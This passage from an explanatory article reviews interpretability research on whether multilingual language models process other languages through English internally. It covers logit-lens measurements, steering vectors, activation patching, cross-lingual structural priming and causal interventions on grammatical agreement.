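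In Mandarin, the share was highest in Gemma 2 (71 percent), whose developers list only English as a training language, and lowest in Aya 23 (41 percent). This fits the idea that the dominant training language determines the internal one, but that idea doesn't explain the difference between Mixtral and Llama, whose developers both list French and German. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models depend more on English, although Mixtral is smaller than Llama only when measured by the parameters it uses for each token.

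The Dutch figures are harder to explain by a shortage of training text alone. Neither Mixtral nor Llama lists Dutch as a training language, yet neither fell back on English more in Dutch than in German. Dutch also shares words such as *water* and *fruit* with English, and for these the lens output could be either language.

If nouns and verbs pass through English and grammatical words do not, that would explain why the translators found English influence much more often in the words and phrases of GPT-4's articles than in their grammar. It would also give little reason to expect a model to drop *las* from *me gustan las patatas fritas*. However, the lens may miss English influence on grammatical words. *Du* means "of the", so no single English token corresponds to it, and a model could follow an English pattern without the lens showing any English word.

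### Steering a model with English sentences

To find out whether these internal states affect what a model writes, Schut and colleagues changed them. They used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the hidden state while the model is writing:

new state = old state + strength × (state for "love" − state for "hate")

Adding this vector should push a text toward love. The researchers made vectors for 72 words from sentences in each language, and a second set to push the model toward writing in a particular language. They counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared and the text didn't break down into repetition. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the models' concepts were language-neutral, vectors from all languages should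 work about equally well.

The sentences may have given English an advantage. The researchers started with English words, whose meanings other languages divide up differently. Their Dutch sentences for "take" contain *nemen* ("take") but also *maken* ("make") and *zorgen* ("care"), probably because Dutch speakers use other verbs for taking a photo or taking care of someone. The French word list for "drink" includes the Dutch *drinken*. A vector made from such a mixture would be less precise whether or not the model's concepts were English. English words also take fewer tokens, averaging 1.4 in Llama compared with 2.1 for Dutch. Vectors for the same topic were in fact similar across languages, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

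### Concepts that belong to no language

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 hold concepts that belong to no language, rather than English translations of everything. These concepts lie closer to English words than to others because the model saw so much English. The lens can display only tokens, so it shows the nearest ones. As evidence, they measured how closely each hidden state lined up with the numbers that determine the next token. On a scale where a typical output token would score about 100 percent, the states scored about 20 percent until layer 70 and rose to only 30 percent at the end. Most of what the middle layers held was therefore not a prediction of an English word.

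The best evidence for shared concepts comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In one run, Llama 2 was translating "book" from German into Italian. In the other, it was translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

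| Layer copied | What the second run produced |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| Later layers | "Book" in Italian |

The copied state carried the output language from layer 12 onward, but the concept only from about layer 16 onward. This order counts against the idea that the model first finishes an answer in English and then decides which language to translate it into.

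Dumas and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for one concept over several prompts, which gave the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. Inserting this average made the model more likely to produce the right Chinese word than inserting the state from a single prompt did. This is evidence against each language having its own version of a concept such as "book", because an average of separate versions should have been a muddle. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. The researchers found the same improvement from averaging across languages in models from the Mistral, Qwen, Aya and Llama 3 families.

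This rules out separate concepts for each language, at least for simple words, but does not fully rule out that the model works in English. If the model turned all five words into something like the English "book", an average of five such states would also work well. A better test would use a distinction that English lacks. French and Spanish have separate verbs for knowing a fact (*savoir*, *saber*) and knowing a person (*connaître*, *conocer*), while English uses "know" for both. If the middle layers held only the English word, a model translating *connaître* into Spanish should often produce *saber*. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts and acknowledge that they did not look at words specific to one language.

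### Different measurements of the same layers

Some researchers still describe the lens results as evidence of internal "English-thinking", a phrase from *LinguaMap* (2026). In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) checked whether other methods give the same result. They compared three ways of identifying the language of a hidden state. They tested up to twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on material that included exam questions in ten languages other than English.

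The first method was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the layer's state resemble the model's final state. The third ignores words. It learns where the states for each language tend to lie, then assigns a new state to the closest group.

The ordinary lens found by far the most English, while the other two methods more often favored the language of the question. In Llama 3.1, for example, the ordinary lens still showed a lot of English from halfway to three-quarters of the way through the layers, where the third method already favored the language of the question. The ordinary lens and the third method also agreed poorly throughout training in the two models whose developers had released intermediate versions.

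None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it may hide an English stage that really exists, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The third method may partly measure a language's script or how its text splits into tokens. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot determine which method is closest to the truth, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

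The differences between models are more reliable, because they appear when the method stays the same. When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate between two languages other than English, Llama 2 kept giving English words a fairly high probability, Aya 23 did so less and Apertus less still. Chat training, which often relies on English conversations, hardly changed the amount of internal English. Schut and colleagues also cite work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that the internal states of Swallow and LLM-jp, two models with a lot of Japanese training, centered on Japanese. Jarvis's second test requires this kind of comparison between models with different dominant languages, and the results suggest that English has no special status apart from its share of the training text.

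### Priming between English, Dutch and Spanish

We can learn little about grammar from single words. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) used a method from psychology to test whether languages share grammatical patterns inside a model. People are more likely to use a passive sentence if they have just heard one. This effect, called structural priming, also occurs in bilinguals when the two sentences are in different languages.

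The researchers illustrate the calculation with invented probabilities. After "The cowboy shows the pirate an apple", a model might give "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" a probability of 0.03 and "The chef gives the swimmer a hat" 0.02, so the version with "to" has 60 percent of the total. After "The cowboy shows an apple to the pirate", the probabilities might be 0.04 and 0.01, which raises its share to 80 percent. The priming effect is the difference between the two shares, 20 percentage points.

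In the main experiments, the first sentence was in one language and the second in another. The table shows how many of the seven multilingual models had a statistically significant effect in the same direction as in people.

| Language | Choice of construction | From that language to English | From English to that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | "Gives a hat to the swimmer" or "gives the swimmer a hat" | 6 | 7 |
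| Dutch | "The scarf of the boy" or "the boy's scarf" | 7 | 7 |
| Spanish | Active or passive | 4 | 6 |
| German | "Gives a hat to the swimmer" or "gives the swimmer a hat" | 1 | 2 |

The German experiments used only 32 first sentences, compared with 192 for Dutch, so the weak German results may reflect the small sample. The Dutch results are surprisingly strong given that Dutch was not an official training language for four of the seven models. These four may have picked up some Dutch by accident or interpreted it through English and German.

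Priming worked in both directions, so English is not the only source of influence. More models showed an effect from English to Spanish than from Spanish to English, but the number of models with a significant result is a poor measure of how strong the effect is.

Both versions of each sentence are grammatical, so priming is not in itself interference, but it could make a model's text less natural. Spanish speakers use the passive with *ser* less than English speakers use theirs, and an English passive in the prompt could lead a model to overuse the Spanish one. But priming requires an English sentence in the prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when a user writes only in Spanish. The clearest effects in the training experiments by Issam and colleagues also required an English sentence in the prompt.

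### Changing singular to plural inside a model

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, intervened directly in the models' grammar. They took pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which should lead to "is" and "are". For each construction and language, they used many such pairs to find a single direction in the hidden state that controlled the choice, separately for each layer and position in the sentence. They then tested the direction on new pairs, changing the state with this formula:

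new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b is the state for "the man", s is the state for "the men", and a is the direction, which has length 1. Suppose a state had only two numbers, with b = (2, 5) and s = (7, 1), and the direction covered only the first number, a = (1, 0). The new state would be (7, 5), with the first number taken from the plural sentence and the second unchanged. If the model then switches from "is" to "are", the first number must matter for agreement.

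Most importantly, the researchers took a direction learned in one language and used it in another. They did this with three constructions, each in up to thirteen languages, covering fifteen languages in all. In each example below, swapping the number that corresponds to the first contrast should change the second.

| Construction | Spanish | Dutch | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | *El hombre / los hombres cerca de la alacena* → *es / son* | *De man / de mannen naast de kast* → *is / zijn* | *L'homme / les hommes près de la table* → *est / sont* |
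| Gender of a pronoun | *Miguel / María corrió porque* → *él / ella* | *Jan / Anna loog omdat* → *hij / zij* | *Pierre / Marie chuchota parce qu'* → *il / elle* |
| Object of an embedded question | Not tested | *Ik weet dat / wat zij* → *hem / zag* | *Je sais qu' / ce qu'elle a vu* → *ça /* end of sentence |

In all four models (1 to 3.4 billion parameters), directions learned in one language changed the outcome in others. The directions had much less effect when the researchers asked for unrelated words, such as "dog" instead of a verb form, or applied the directions to a different construction. The agreement directions, which the researchers had trained on "is" and "are", also worked with "has" and "have", so the models had not simply learned translations of two words. The corresponding check for embedded questions was less conclusive.

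Language family explained only part of the sharing. Directions for verb agreement sometimes worked better between related languages than between unrelated ones, depending on the model and the position in the sentence. For embedded questions, family made no significant difference. Overall grammatical similarity between two languages predicted sharing better than family did, and it did so in all three constructions.

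The researchers also asked whether languages with more training text were more central to this sharing. They could test this only on mGPT, which was trained on 61 languages and has public training data. The correlation between a language's amount of training text and its centrality was weak for verb agreement (0.23) and embedded questions (0.20). For pronouns it was 0.72, too high to dismiss, though still below the correlation with how typical the language's grammar was (0.85). Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages. Overall, the results suggest a network of languages that share grammar where they are alike, more than a system in which every sentence passes through English grammar.

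### From internal English to wrong answers

This kind of sharing should often help. A model that has learned from English text that plural subjects take plural verbs can use the same direction for *los hombres son*. English can also help when models use it in visible text rather than in hidden states. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often translate a task into English before planning. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports an experiment that took the translation tool away from four models. After controlling for length, results in different languages agreed less, and the drop was larger for models that had relied more on translation. This shows that working through English can make a model more consistent across languages, though not necessarily more accurate.

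In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, with English as half of the text, and saved it 200 times during training. The model learned to copy words before it learned to translate them. Copying gives the right answer when a Spanish word such as *incorrectamente* is also correct in Portuguese, but it also produced errors. When asked for the French translation of the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken"), the model copied the first token, *irr*, and completed it as the French word *irréparable* ("irreparable") instead of answering *erroné*.

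The researchers located part of this mechanism in the first three layers. When they halved the influence of the relevant parameters, the model wrongly copied fewer words, but its translation accuracy also fell slightly, mostly on words where copying had been correct. None of the other studies comes as close to linking an internal mechanism with a particular wrong word, but the cause here was the German word in the prompt, not English. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the finished model, the nine languages' words for a concept separated only in the top third of the layers, which fits the idea of shared concepts.

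A word decoded from a middle layer with the lens may also have no effect on the answer. Schut and colleagues found vulgar Dutch words in Llama 3.1's hidden states while it was writing a harmless Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping and chatting with her friends, but none of those words appeared in the sentence. English words found in the same layers could likewise have no effect on the answer.

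Internal English and English-like errors seem to vary together across models. In the CALQUE test, Swallow and LLM-jp, whose internal states center on Japanese, accepted fewer English patterns in Japanese than the English-centric models did. But extra Japanese training could have caused both differences. Bayazit and colleagues also cite Ozaki and colleagues (2025), who studied how a model's internal language relates to its task performance, not what causes particular errors. None of the experiments above tests whether a model is more likely to make an English-like error in sentences where its middle layers show more English. Even if it were, the model might have learned both from translated training text.

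Word meanings would be a good place to start. Llama models often gave Spanish words meanings that only their English equivalents have. GPT-4o made the same kind of error when it gave *agarre* ("grip") the meaning "understanding". A researcher could check whether the English word is easier to read in Llama's middle layers when the model makes such an error than when it gives a correct meaning.

Grammar allows a stricter test, because researchers can change the suspected cause. "Police" is plural in English, while *la policía* is singular in Spanish. *El ejército* ("the army") also refers to many people, but "army" is normally singular in American English. Using the method of Boguraev and colleagues, researchers could measure whether a model's hidden state for *la policía* lies further toward the plural than its state for *el ejército*. If it did, they could move it back to the singular and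 see whether the model stopped accepting the plural verb in *la policía son*. A model trained only on Spanish should not show the difference between the two hidden states.
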